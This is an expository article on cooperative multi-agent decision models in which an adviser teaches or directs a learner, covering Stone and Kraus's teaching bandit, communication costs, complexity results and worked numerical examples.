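# Shared-reward decision processes with an advising agent: when advice teaches, when it directs, and what can be delegated

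## Several agents, one reward, and an adviser among them

A shared-reward decision process is a mathematical model of a team. Several agents act in one environment, each controls part of what happens, and all receive the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. In one family of these models, an adviser tries to improve the choices of another agent, the learner, whose behaviour changes with experience or advice. The adviser might be a program that suggests treatments to a doctor, or an experienced robot working beside a new one. The models draw on economic team theory and sequential decision theory.

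Agents that share a reward have no conflicts of interest, but one may know how to bring about the outcome they both want when the other does not. Advice matters because of this difference in knowledge.

One question is whether the adviser changes only what the learner does now, or also what it will do later. A passenger who names the right turn at each junction is directing the driver, who arrives on time but will need the same help next week. If the passenger gets the driver to remember the route, that is teaching. Teaching changes the learner's memory, meaning whatever the learner carries from one step to the next that shapes its later choices, such as counts, estimates, or the weights of a neural network.

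Learning requires trying unfamiliar options, observing the rewards, and turning the observations into estimates, and a team can assign these jobs to different agents. Delegating learning in this way is separate from delegating action, which means letting another agent choose an action, and a team can do either without the other.

### From one decision maker to a team

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and a reward $R(s,a)$. It also has either a horizon (the number of rounds before everything stops) or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every round of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing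 actions in states, and its value function is the total reward to expect from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The action value $Q$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ once and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q$ under that policy. Most of what an adviser could usefully tell a learner concerns $Q$: which action has the highest value, by how much, or which rewards and transitions produce that value.

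A bandit is the special case with one state. Each option, or arm, pays out from a fixed distribution that the agent does not know, with mean $\mu_k$ for arm $k$. Nothing the agent does changes the world, so the only reason to choose an arm that looks worse is to find out more about it. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best arm, whose mean is $\mu^*$:

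$$\text{Regret}(T)=T\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\Big].$$

An agent choosing between an arm that pays 1 and an arm that pays 0 adds an average of half a point of regret per round for as long as it chooses by coin toss, and none once it settles on the better arm.

An MDP can be extended to a team with few changes. In a multiagent MDP (MMDP), $n$ agents share one utility function. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) describes it as a special kind of cooperative game. An MMDP is a tuple $\langle S, A_1,\dots,A_n, P, R\rangle$. Each agent $i$ picks its component $a_i$ of a joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, the joint action determines the transition, and every agent receives the same reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$. Every agent sees the full state.

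### When a central planner is enough

If everyone in such a team also knows the model, an adviser has nothing to teach them. A planner can treat the joint action as the action of one large agent, solve the resulting MDP, and tell each member its part. Guestrin, Koller and Parr start from this view in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*.

The agents must still agree on which optimal joint action to take. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match. Both matching pairs are optimal, so the agents can still choose different sides even when both know this. Boutilier discusses conventions that a designer imposes in advance and conventions that the agents learn. An order from the planner telling them which side to choose works just as well.

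The equivalence extends to agents that see different things if they can send messages without reducing the reward. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) divide each round into phases in which the agents observe, then send messages, then act. A message changes the receivers' beliefs but not the world, and its own contribution to the reward is zero or negative. They prove that if messages do not reduce the reward, a team whose members report everything they observe does at least as well as a team with any other communication policy, provided that it acts optimally on the reports. The proof is a simulation argument. An agent that has heard everything can work out what each teammate would have sent under the other policy and what it would have known itself, and then act as it would have acted. A team that reports everything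 therefore faces the same problem as a single agent that has all the observations.

The argument also covers a team that does not know the payoffs, as long as its members start from the same beliefs. A single planner can treat the unknown payoffs as a hidden part of the state, estimate them from everyone's pooled observations, and decide who should try which arm. The members only have to report what they see and follow orders, and they need no understanding of their own.

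For this to hold, Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly, that agents forget nothing, and that all of them hold the same model of the world and know that they do. The planner also needs enough computing power, since ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in every state. Guestrin and colleagues therefore assume that the large MDP has a compact, factored representation.

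### What gives an adviser a job

Relax these assumptions one at a time and an adviser acquires something to do, though not always something that deserves the name of teaching.

The obvious case is unequal knowledge, where the adviser knows the payoffs and the learner does not. (Agents with the same reward can also hold contradictory beliefs, which are harder to deal with than missing knowledge.) But unequal knowledge alone gives the adviser a reason to talk, not to teach. If messages are unlimited and don't reduce the team's reward, the adviser can name the right action every round, and the team loses nothing if the learner never finds out why.

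The agents' abilities may differ too. An adviser may know what to do but be unable to do it, or a learner may have the correct goal but too little computing power to turn it into good behaviour. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, by Liu, Singh and colleagues, gives an example of the second case. They tested pairs of planning agents in small grid worlds, with limited computing time per decision and no way to communicate. In one world, food kept appearing at the ends of corridors while a shelter broke down with probability 0.3 at each step, so one agent should gather food and the other repair the shelter. Measured by the team reward, pairs did better when each agent planned with a reward function it had learned for itself than when both planned with the team reward directly. This was true even when the computing time spent on the extra learning was counted against them. An agent with limited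 computing power can therefore sometimes serve the team better by planning with a reward other than the team's true objective.

Teaching becomes worthwhile when each message reduces the shared reward, or when the adviser has an advice budget (a maximum number of messages it may send). A message that makes later messages unnecessary then has value beyond its effect on the present choice.

The adviser usually cannot rewrite the learner directly, so it has to work through the learner's existing update rule. This takes time even for an unrealistically powerful teacher. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) considers a class of learners that includes Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and adjusts an entry after each experience. The strongest teacher in that analysis can invent any experience, including ones the real environment could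 never produce. It still needs $S$ steps for an environment with $S$ states, because each step can fix the ranking of actions in only one state.

### The difficulty of acting on separate information

When agents cannot pool what they see, the appropriate model is the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the MMDP with a set of observations for each agent and a table of probabilities for who observes what. Each agent's policy now maps that agent's own observation history to an action, but all agents still share the same reward.

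*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) showed how much harder planning becomes when agents have separate observations. The problem is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given amount. For an ordinary MDP, a computer can do this in polynomial time, which roughly means that the time stays manageable as the problem grows. For two agents with separate observations, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it could guess a solution and only had to check it, and "complete" means that this problem is as hard as any in the class. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than the class of polynomial-time problems, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Most also believe that guessing helps at this scale, and if they are right,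 the worst cases take more than exponential time.

A small example helps show why. With two possible observations, two actions and five rounds, a policy for one agent has to name an action for each of the $1+2+4+8+16=31$ histories it might have seen, so each agent has $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. Nobody can choose the best policy for each agent separately, because the best policy for one depends on how the other responds to things the first cannot see.

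The result holds even when the two agents' observations together determine the state exactly, so the team has all the information it needs, but divided between the agents. Bernstein and colleagues use this division in their proof. Each agent privately receives a random square on an enormous board and has to name a tile for it. The pair avoids a penalty only if both answers fit one legal tiling of the whole board, which they must have agreed on beforehand.

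Pynadath and Tambe also account for any penalty for sending messages. Each entry in the table is the complexity class for which the team's planning problem is complete. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE, the class for a single agent with partial observations, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

| What the agents observe | Free messages | Costly messages, or none |
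|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the state | P | P |
| Together, their observations determine the state | P | NEXP |
| Even together, their observations leave the state uncertain | PSPACE | NEXP |

If agents can communicate without penalty, the team's problem moves from the right-hand column to the left. If each message reduces the reward, the problem can stay on the right. These are worst-case results over all problems of a type. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* identifies classes of team problems of intermediate difficulty, such as those where each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world. So the theorem rules out a good general method, but there may still be a good solution for a particular adviser and learner.

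### What a message is worth

The smallest model with advice has an adviser that only talks and a learner that only acts. The state of the world is $s$, and the learner's memory is $z$. One round goes as follows.

1. The adviser sees $s$ and $z$, and either sends a message $m$ or stays silent, which is the action $\varnothing$.
2. The learner chooses an action by its own fixed rule, given $s$, $z$ and the message if there is one.
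3. The world pays a reward $r$ and moves to $s'$. The team pays $c(m)$ for the message; silence is free.
4. The learner updates its memory to $z'$, again by its own rule, from the message and from what happened.

For the adviser, this is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair $(s,z)$. The learner is a part of the environment that changes with experience. If the adviser cannot read the learner's memory, as is usual with people, the problem is partially observable. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses a very similar setup. Its adviser may suggest any of the student's actions or take a no-advice action, and a designer can penalize each piece of advice. The adviser observes the student's current action values, a compact substitute for the student's memory, but not the full set of parameters.

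Now compare sending $m$ with staying silent. Let $W(s,z)$ be the value of continuing from world state $s$ with memory $z$, given what the adviser will do afterwards, and let the subscripts $m$ and $\varnothing$ mark what follows the message and what follows silence. The advantage of the message is

$$\Delta(m)=\mathbb{E}[r_m-r_\varnothing]-c(m)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s'_m,z'_m)-W(s'_\varnothing,z'_\varnothing)\big].$$

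Adding and subtracting $W(s'_m,z'_\varnothing)$ inside the last term gives

$$\Delta(m)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_m-r_\varnothing]-c(m)}_{\text{immediate gain}}+\underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s'_m,z'_\varnothing)-W(s'_\varnothing,z'_\varnothing)\big]}_{\text{world gain}}+\underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s'_m,z'_m)-W(s'_m,z'_\varnothing)\big]}_{\text{memory gain}}.$$

For the driver at the junction, the immediate gain is the pleasanter stretch of road just ahead. The world gain is the advantage of being on the right road while remembering the route no better than before. The memory gain is the value of knowing the way. Only the memory gain comes from teaching, while the other two come from directing.

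This split is a bookkeeping device introduced here to make very different cases comparable, not a published theorem. One weakness is that the sizes of the world gain and the memory gain depend on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose a message brings a learner to a piano and also teaches it to play, and the reward is 1 only when someone who can play sits at a piano. If the learner is moved first, the move gains nothing and the lesson gains 1. If the lesson comes first, it gains nothing and the move gains 1. The total is the same, but all the credit has shifted from teaching to directing.

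Researchers who study causation have long known about this problem. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, dating from 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect on the patient if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but has one if aspirin is held at some positive level. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives both ways of dividing a total effect into a direct and an indirect part, and both are algebraically correct.

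*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published work to the three-part split. It measures how much of an action's effect in an MMDP passes through the agents' later actions and how much through the changed state of the environment. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant fail to treat a patient's sepsis successfully. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation. They attribute 0.374 of that to how the clinician and AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 to the patient's changed condition. They also found that the two effects do not always add up to the total when both are measured from what actually happened. They prove that they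 can get an exact sum by measuring one of the two in reverse, as Pearl had done for direct and indirect effects. However, the agents in this model have fixed policies. Their later actions change because the patient's condition changes, not because they have learned anything, so the decomposition has no counterpart to the memory gain.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also face a technical difficulty that the three-part split shares. The term $W(s'_m,z'_\varnothing)$ combines the world after a message with the memory after silence, which never occur together. It is well defined only if we ask how both branches would have gone under the same random draws. In a simulator, this means reusing the random numbers. With recorded data, it requires extra assumptions about how chance enters the process, which data alone cannot confirm.

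From here on, we measure the world gain first, then how much the changed memory is worth given the world as the message left it. The order does not matter in a bandit, which has only one state and therefore no world gain. This makes bandits a good place to look for pure teaching.

If the adviser will always be present and its orders will always be free and right, $W(s,z)$ is the same for every memory $z$, so the memory gain of any message is zero, as in the central planner case. The memory gain can be negative when a learner that follows orders avoids mistakes it would have learned from. It can be positive even for a bare order, since a learner that carries out the order and sees a good reward may update its estimates. Whether a message teaches therefore depends on the learner's update rule as much as on the wording. Omidshafiei and colleagues similarly warn that a student can earn reward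 by carrying out advised actions without learning anything, so an adviser trained on that reward may be a poor one.

### Orders or explanations: a constructed example

In this example, the task has one state, so the world gain drops out. Each round, the right action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. Without advice, the learner is right half the time and does not improve. The adviser can send an order or an explanation. An order subtracts 0.2 from the reward and guarantees the right action for one round, but does not change the learner's memory. An explanation subtracts 1, and from that round on the learner is right with probability 0.9.

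Without advice the team expects 0.5 a round. With an order every round it gets $1-0.2=0.8$, a gain of 0.3 a round. With one explanation at the start it gets 0.9 a round, a gain of 0.4 a round minus the single payment of 1. Over $n$ rounds the two are equal when

$$0.3\,n=0.4\,n-1,$$

which is to say at $n=10$.

| Rounds | Gain from orders | Gain from one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
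| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 19.0 |

With discounting instead of a fixed end, explaining and giving orders break even at $\gamma=0.9$, where each is worth 3. The learner's regret grows by 0.5 a round without help, by 0.1 with an explanation, and not at all under orders, though the orders reduce the team's reward by 0.2 a round.

The memory gain from an explanation depends on what the adviser would otherwise do in later rounds. If it would stay silent, the changed memory is worth 0.4 in each of them. If it would keep giving orders, the untaught learner brings in 0.8 a round and the taught one 0.9, so the memory is worth only 0.1. The break-even point does not change, because the explanation leaves the team 0.9 worse off in the first round than an order would, and nine later rounds at 0.1 make up exactly that. But the measured value of teaching differs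 by a factor of four for the same learner with the same knowledge, so any claim about that value needs to specify what help the learner would have had without the teaching.

The break-even point of ten rounds depends on the chosen penalties. If an order reduces the reward by $c$, explaining breaks even after $1/(c-0.1)$ rounds, which is five rounds for $c = 0.3$ and twenty for $c = 0.15$. If $c$ is 0.1 or less, explaining never catches up, because an order then reduces the reward by no more than the errors the taught learner still makes.

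Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, study a published counterpart of this choice. Their setting is a contextual bandit, in which the available actions vary from round to round but no action affects the next round. A forager meets patches of three mushrooms out of nine possible kinds, and the reward of a mushroom is the sum of fixed values for its features, such as being green or spotted. A speaker who knows those values, and who sees the first patch, makes one utterance. It can be an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a description of what one feature is worth. The listener then forages for $H$ rounds, and the speaker weighs the present patch against the future ones:

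$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}.$$

When $H=1$, only the patch in front of the listener counts. As $H$ grows, nearly all the weight shifts to patches that neither agent has seen yet.

Sumers and colleagues simulated this for all 84 possible first patches. At short horizons, instructions did better and reached the highest possible average reward, 1.75. At longer horizons, descriptions did better, and a speaker free to use both eventually used only descriptions. In one patch, the simulated speaker favoured the best mushroom on view when the horizon was short. At a somewhat longer horizon it described the very bad blue feature, and at a long horizon it described the green feature, which made no difference in that patch but mattered most elsewhere. The speaker model also predicted how people chose their words in an online experiment.

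The crossover has a different cause here than in the constructed example. Neither kind of utterance carries a penalty, so descriptions lose at short horizons only because they help less with the current choice. An instruction also has some memory gain, so it is not a pure order. The listener keeps picking the named mushroom whenever it appears, which happens in a third of all patches.

In both models the adviser can use language to explain. A teacher that can only act in front of the learner has to teach through its choice of actions, and so gives up reward it could otherwise have earned. Having more time does not always make teaching the better choice for such a teacher.

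## A teacher that can teach only by what it does

Stone and Kraus (2010), in *To Teach or not to Teach?*, imagine a robot that collects discarded cans from two beaches. It tries each beach once at the start of the month, and from then on it goes wherever it has found more cans per trip. Years later, when nobody can reprogram it, its owners build a second robot that can look up how busy every beach will be and can also reach a third, more popular beach. The robots take turns. Each sees where the other went and how many cans it brought back, and they have no other way to communicate. Each day the new robot can either go to the third beach and collect the most cans, or go to one of the old beaches, where its haul might change where the old robot goes next.

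Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation between agents that had no chance to coordinate beforehand. Stone and Kraus model it as a bandit with two players. The learner can pull Arm 1 or Arm 2, and the teacher can pull either of those or a third arm, which has the highest mean ($\mu_*>\mu_1>\mu_2$). In each round the teacher pulls first and the learner second, and both want to maximize the expected total payoff. The teacher knows every payoff distribution, the number of rounds left and the rule by which the learner chooses. The learner knows none of the distributions, but both agents see the result of every pull.

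The learner greedily pulls whichever of its two arms has the higher average payoff so far, counting the teacher's pulls along with its own, and it treats an untried arm's average as infinite. It therefore needs to remember only four numbers: the number of pulls ($n_1$, $n_2$) and the total payoff ($m_1$, $m_2$) for each of its arms.

Demonstrating Arm 1 immediately loses $\mu_*-\mu_1$ of expected reward. With no world gain to offset this loss, the demonstration can be right only if the change in the learner's memory is worth more.

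### When a demonstration is worth making

Suppose the three means are 10, 9 and 5, and one round is left. The learner has seen one reward from each of its arms. These happened to be 6 from Arm 1 and 7 from Arm 2, so the learner wrongly prefers Arm 2.

If the teacher pulls the best arm, the learner pulls Arm 2 and the team expects $10+5=15$. If the teacher pulls Arm 1 instead and gets more than 8, the average for Arm 1 rises above 7 and the learner switches. Call the probability of this $\eta$. The team then expects

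$$9+9\eta+5(1-\eta)=14+4\eta,$$

which is more than 16 if $\eta$ is above one half, as Stone and Kraus assume. In fact any $\eta$ above one quarter would do, because the teacher gives up 1 point for a chance $\eta$ of gaining 4.

The teacher can't tell the learner that Arm 1 is better. It can only produce one more sample and hope for a high one. If the arm yields less than 8, the team has lost a point for nothing.

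### Two demonstrations that never pay

Stone and Kraus prove two results that hold for any payoff distributions. One is that the teacher should never pull an arm that the learner is about to pull anyway. The argument compares two plans. In the first, the teacher demonstrates Arm 1 when the learner was about to choose it, and the learner then makes another pull. In the second, the teacher pulls the best arm twice while the learner makes those same two pulls itself. Both plans leave the learner with the same memory, so the second teacher can then copy the first, one round behind. The second plan gains two pulls of the best arm, worth $2\mu_*$, and loses the first plan's final round, worth at most $\mu_*+\mu_1$, so it earns at least $\mu_*-\mu_1$ more.

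This rules out teaching at the very start. A learner that has not yet tried its arms will try them without encouragement, and the teacher does better to pull the best arm in the meantime. The teacher does some of the exploring only when the learner would otherwise leave it undone.

The other result is that the teacher should never pull Arm 2. This isn't obvious, because a bad payoff from Arm 2 might discourage the learner from pulling it. But if the learner currently prefers Arm 2, it is about to pull that arm and can see a bad payoff itself. The case where the learner already prefers Arm 1 is harder. Barrett and Stone (2011), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits*, give a proof for this case with discounted rewards.

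Each arm's future payoffs are like a face-down deck of cards, where each pull turns over the next card. One teacher begins by pulling Arm 2. A second teacher stays on the best arm until the learner's own pulls have turned over the cards needed to work out what the first team would have done up to some round. From then on it copies the first teacher. The second team comes out ahead whether or not that moment arrives. If it does, the second team lags behind the first team's sequence of pulls only because it has spent extra pulls on the best arm, and the pulls it misses at the end are worth no more than those extra ones. If it doesn't, the second team has pulled the best arm more often and the worst arm less often than the first team.

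When the learner has more than two arms, the teacher should still never demonstrate the worst one, but the best choice among the others can be surprising. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*. The learner's arms have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.095 and 0.0001, and the teacher's own arm has 0.101. The learner has seen success rates of 1/3, 1/4 and 7/24, so it is about to pull the first arm, which is its best. But a single failure would lower that arm's observed rate to 1/4, and the nearly worthless third arm would then look best. With two rounds left, the teacher should demonstrate the second arm to guard against that switch. This has an expected value of 0.3215, compared with 0.3202 if the teacher pulls its own arm.

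### The condition for one round

Suppose each pull pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, the success probabilities are $p_*>p_1>p_2$, and the learner currently prefers Arm 2. A last-round demonstration is then worth it exactly when two conditions hold.

A success must be able to change the learner's mind:

$$\frac{m_1+1}{n_1+1}>\frac{m_2}{n_2}.$$

If it can't, the teacher is giving up reward for nothing. If it can, the team expects $p_*+p_2$ without a demonstration. With one, the teacher's pull is worth $p_1$, and the learner's is worth $p_1$ if the demonstration succeeds and $p_2$ if it fails, for a total of $p_1+p_1^2+(1-p_1)p_2$. Subtracting one from the other, the demonstration is better when

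$$p_*-p_1<p_1(p_1-p_2).$$

The left side is what the teacher gives up, and the right side is the chance that the demonstration succeeds times the improvement in the learner's pull.

Stone and colleagues try this with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16. The learner has seen one success in three pulls of Arm 1 and two in five pulls of Arm 2. A success would raise Arm 1's average to 2/4, above 2/5, so the first condition holds. The second narrowly fails because the teacher would give up 0.1 for an expected benefit of $0.4\times0.24=0.096$.

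A successful lesson here would move the learner's estimate for Arm 1 from 0.33 to 0.5, which is further from the true value of 0.4. The learner would still choose better, because a greedy learner's choice depends only on how it ranks the arms, and it would now rank the two correctly.

### More rounds do not always favour teaching

With more rounds to come, the teacher has to consider what the learner will see and do afterwards. Stone and Kraus solve this by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round. Their program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of $m_1$, $n_1$, $m_2$, $n_2$ and the number of rounds left. With no rounds left, every entry is zero. With one round left, the program calculates the value of demonstrating and of not demonstrating, and stores the larger. With two rounds left, each choice leads with known probabilities to entries already filled in,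 so the program uses those entries to calculate the two values. It repeats this for each earlier round until it reaches the first.

The size of the table determines how long this takes. Over $R$ rounds both agents can pull Arm 1, so its count and its number of successes can each take roughly $2R$ values. Only the learner ever pulls Arm 2, which gives roughly $R$ values for each of its two numbers, and the number of rounds left adds another factor of $R$:

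$$2R\cdot 2R\cdot R\cdot R\cdot R=4R^5.$$

Doubling the number of rounds multiplies this bound by 32. That is manageable for short problems, but each additional arm available to the learner adds two to the exponent. When payoffs are normally distributed, there is no finite table to fill in. Stone and Kraus give an exact rule only for the last round. They tried three rules of thumb for longer games, and none was consistently the best.

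One would expect that the more rounds are left, the more a lesson is worth, since the learner has longer to use it. The constructed example of orders and explanations worked that way. Here is what Stone and colleagues found for the learner with one success in three and two in five:

| Rounds left | Teacher's best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pull the best arm |
| 2 | Demonstrate Arm 1 |
| 3 or 4 | Pull the best arm |
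| 5 to 16 | Demonstrate Arm 1 |

Stone and Kraus also found a case in which the teacher should teach with one round left but not with two. The success probabilities are 0.076075 for the teacher's arm, 0.076 for Arm 1 and 0.075 for Arm 2. The learner has seen 3,020 successes in 40,000 pulls of Arm 1 and 910 in 12,052 pulls of Arm 2, so it wrongly prefers Arm 2, whose observed average is 0.075506 compared with 0.075500 for Arm 1.

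With one round left, the demonstration gives up 0.000075 for an expected benefit of 0.000076, so it is just worth making. With two rounds left, demonstrating first lowers the team's expected reward from 0.303075 to 0.302228. Left alone, the learner pulls Arm 2, which fails with probability 0.925. One failure brings Arm 2's average below Arm 1's, so the learner will almost certainly correct itself in time for the last round.

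Stone and Kraus give that explanation, but a second reason follows from their numbers. The demonstration would fail with probability 0.924, and a failure would lower Arm 1's average to 0.075498. Even a failed pull of Arm 2 would then leave Arm 2 very slightly ahead. So a failed demonstration wastes a turn and also prevents the learner from correcting its mistake.

The margins in this example are too small to justify building a robot around them. But the example shows that extra rounds can weaken the case for teaching, so checking whether teaching is worthwhile with one round left doesn't settle whether it is with more.

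In one run with 15 rounds, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, and one success already seen from each of the learner's arms, the program computed 81,600 decisions. Not teaching was the right choice in 80,300 of them, or 98 percent. Stone and Kraus report that the share seems to be at least 90 percent in general, even when the correct first move is to teach. These figures count each possible situation once, however unlikely, including those where the learner already prefers the right arm, so they don't measure the fraction of its turns a teacher would spend teaching in an actual game. Still, teaching seems worthwhile only in rather particular circumstances when the teacher must give up its own best option.

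### How much depends on knowing the learner

These results all assume that the learner follows a fixed rule and that the teacher knows it. Stone and Kraus justify this by citing old machines that nobody can reprogram, which is reasonable for their robots. For most other learners it is a strong assumption, and the results can depend on small details of the rule.

In the two-round row of the table above, Stone and colleagues put the value of demonstrating at 1.3544 and of not demonstrating at 1.32. When the learner's two averages are equal, their program has it choose Arm 2, and such ties come up easily when the counts are this small. If the learner tossed a coin instead, the same calculation would give 1.3832 for demonstrating and 1.4208 for not demonstrating. Not demonstrating would then be the better choice, so a teacher would need to know how its teammate breaks ties.

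The teacher would also need to know more than the learner's averages. In the same problem with four rounds left, it should teach a learner that has seen two successes in six pulls of Arm 1, but not one that has seen one success in three. Both learners have the same average, but a single new result changes their averages by different amounts.

Other changes matter less. Stone and Kraus return to the example with means 10, 9 and 5, and let the learner pull a random arm one time in a hundred. Teaching is still worth about 16 and not teaching about 15. Barrett and Stone replace the known number of rounds with a discount factor, which can represent a constant chance that the game will end, and both theorems still hold. Teaching can also still be optimal. In the same example, with $\eta=0.6$ and a discount factor of 0.05, demonstrating yields at least 16.92 and not demonstrating yields at most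 16.0. But these bounds separate the two choices only when the discount factor is small, so they don't show how often teaching is optimal for a patient team.

The greedy learner needs a teacher because it can abandon a good arm after one unlucky pull and never go back. A learner that explored more would keep checking its rejected arms and find many of these mistakes itself, leaving less for a teacher to do.

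In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz had already studied what a teacher can do without a good model of the student. They too planned the teaching as an MDP over the student's internal state, for a teacher and student who repeatedly play a game with two actions each. In most of their work, however, the teacher's own payoff does not count. Its only goal is for the student to choose a certain action as often as possible, so it never has to weigh the benefit of teaching against the payoff it gives up.

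Their main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The teacher had to get the student to cooperate. One kind of student kept a single running value for each action. Because the researchers knew its update rule and current values, they could compute a nearly optimal way to teach it. The computation used about 40,000 possible student states, and the teaching worked very well. A student that also remembered the last joint action would have needed about $10^{18}$ states, too many for this method to be practical.

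So they tried tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous move and needs no model of the student. It taught the simple student poorly, because that student learned only from the immediate payoff of each action. It worked far better with the student that remembered the last move, even though that student was harder to model. Cooperation came close to 100 percent when this student experimented enough. It could connect its own defection with the teacher's defection one step later, so the copying worked as reward and punishment.

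Brafman and Tennenholtz studied one problem where teaching uses up the teacher's own effort. Two agents push a block for 10,000 steps, each pushing hard or gently, and the designer wants as many hard pushes as possible in total. A teacher that always pushes gently gives the student a strong incentive to push hard, but limits the total to 10,000 hard pushes. The total is much higher if the teacher pushes gently until the student has learned to push hard, and then pushes hard too. The result depends sharply on when the teacher switches. When both agents were learners, they made only 7,618 hard pushes.

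### Adding messages

Demonstrations are a clumsy way to pass on knowledge. *Communicating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett, Agmon and colleagues, 2014) lets the knowledgeable agent send messages. The agent joins an existing team of $n$ agents, and they all choose between the same two arms, each of which either gives a reward or gives nothing. Each round begins with a communication phase, and then everyone pulls an arm. The agent can report its last pull and the resulting reward, report its average reward and number of pulls for an arm, or suggest that the others pull a certain arm. Each message reduces the team's reward.

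The first two kinds of message can teach because they add evidence to the team's pooled counts. A suggestion does not change the counts and is closer to an order, although the teammates may ignore it. The planning model stores the latest suggestion, so that suggestion can influence more than one choice.

The agent may know the true payoff probabilities, but it cannot send them and can report only what it has seen. It may therefore be worth pulling a worse arm to get an observation to report. As in the original bandit, the agent may still sacrifice payoff to teach, though it can now use one observation in several kinds of message.

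Barrett and colleagues show that if the agent knows the arms and its teammates' rule, it can compute the best plan in time polynomial in the number of rounds and teammates. The same is true if it knows only that the team follows one of two deterministic rules, since it can eliminate a rule as soon as the team does something that rule would not produce. For a continuous range of rules, the agent can get as close as it likes to the best plan in polynomial time, even if it does not know the arms at the start. These results relax the assumption of a known learner, but the rules must still come from families that the agent knows in advance, and the proofs assume that the teammates share everything they learn with one another.

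The bound on the number of states is polynomial but still very large. It is $6n^4R^{13}$, or about $1.4\times10^{17}$ for seven teammates and ten rounds. In their experiments, Barrett and colleagues therefore used a planner that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. With teammates drawn from the expected families, this planner earned significantly more than either an agent that silently pulled the best arm or one that always reported its last pull. Its advantage shrank as the penalty for sending messages increased.

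A harder test used teams that students had written for a course assignment without planning for a newcomer. These teams did not always share what they knew, which broke one of the planner's assumptions. They found the best arm quickly, and every kind of newcomer did about equally well. The researchers then rigged the first five rounds so that the best arm rewarded the teammates less often than it normally would. Planning what to communicate then helped, even though the planner's model of its teammates was wrong. This fits the pattern from the bandit without messages, in which a knowledgeable agent can help teammates misled by early bad luck but has little to teach those who would soon find the best arm anyway.

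Some later work on ad hoc teams keeps the unknown teammates but leaves out the teaching. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, assumes that each teammate follows a fixed policy that the new agent doesn't know. (Nigam calls the new agent the learner, the reverse of the usage here.) The agent arrives with a library of policies practised with other teams. In each situation, it takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies, where value reflects the agent's own contribution to the team's reward. This works when the library contains some relevant skills, but the agent can struggle when it contains none. The agent must adapt to its teammates because its actions can't change their policies, so the memory gain of every action is zero.

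### A learner that asks why

When the teacher passes up an arm worth 10 to pull Arm 1, Stone and Kraus's learner records the payoff but ignores the choice. The choice is useful evidence, because the teacher would never demonstrate the worse of the learner's two arms. A learner that used this fact would know after one demonstration that Arm 1 is the better of the two, whatever the payoff. In the example with means 10, 9 and 5, the round would then be worth $9+9=18$ instead of $14+4\eta$.

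*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a team in which the learner does pay attention to such choices. A person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot has to work it out from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the team can do better when the person chooses an informative demonstration, even if it is a slightly worse performance, than when the person simply does the task as well as possible while the robot watches.

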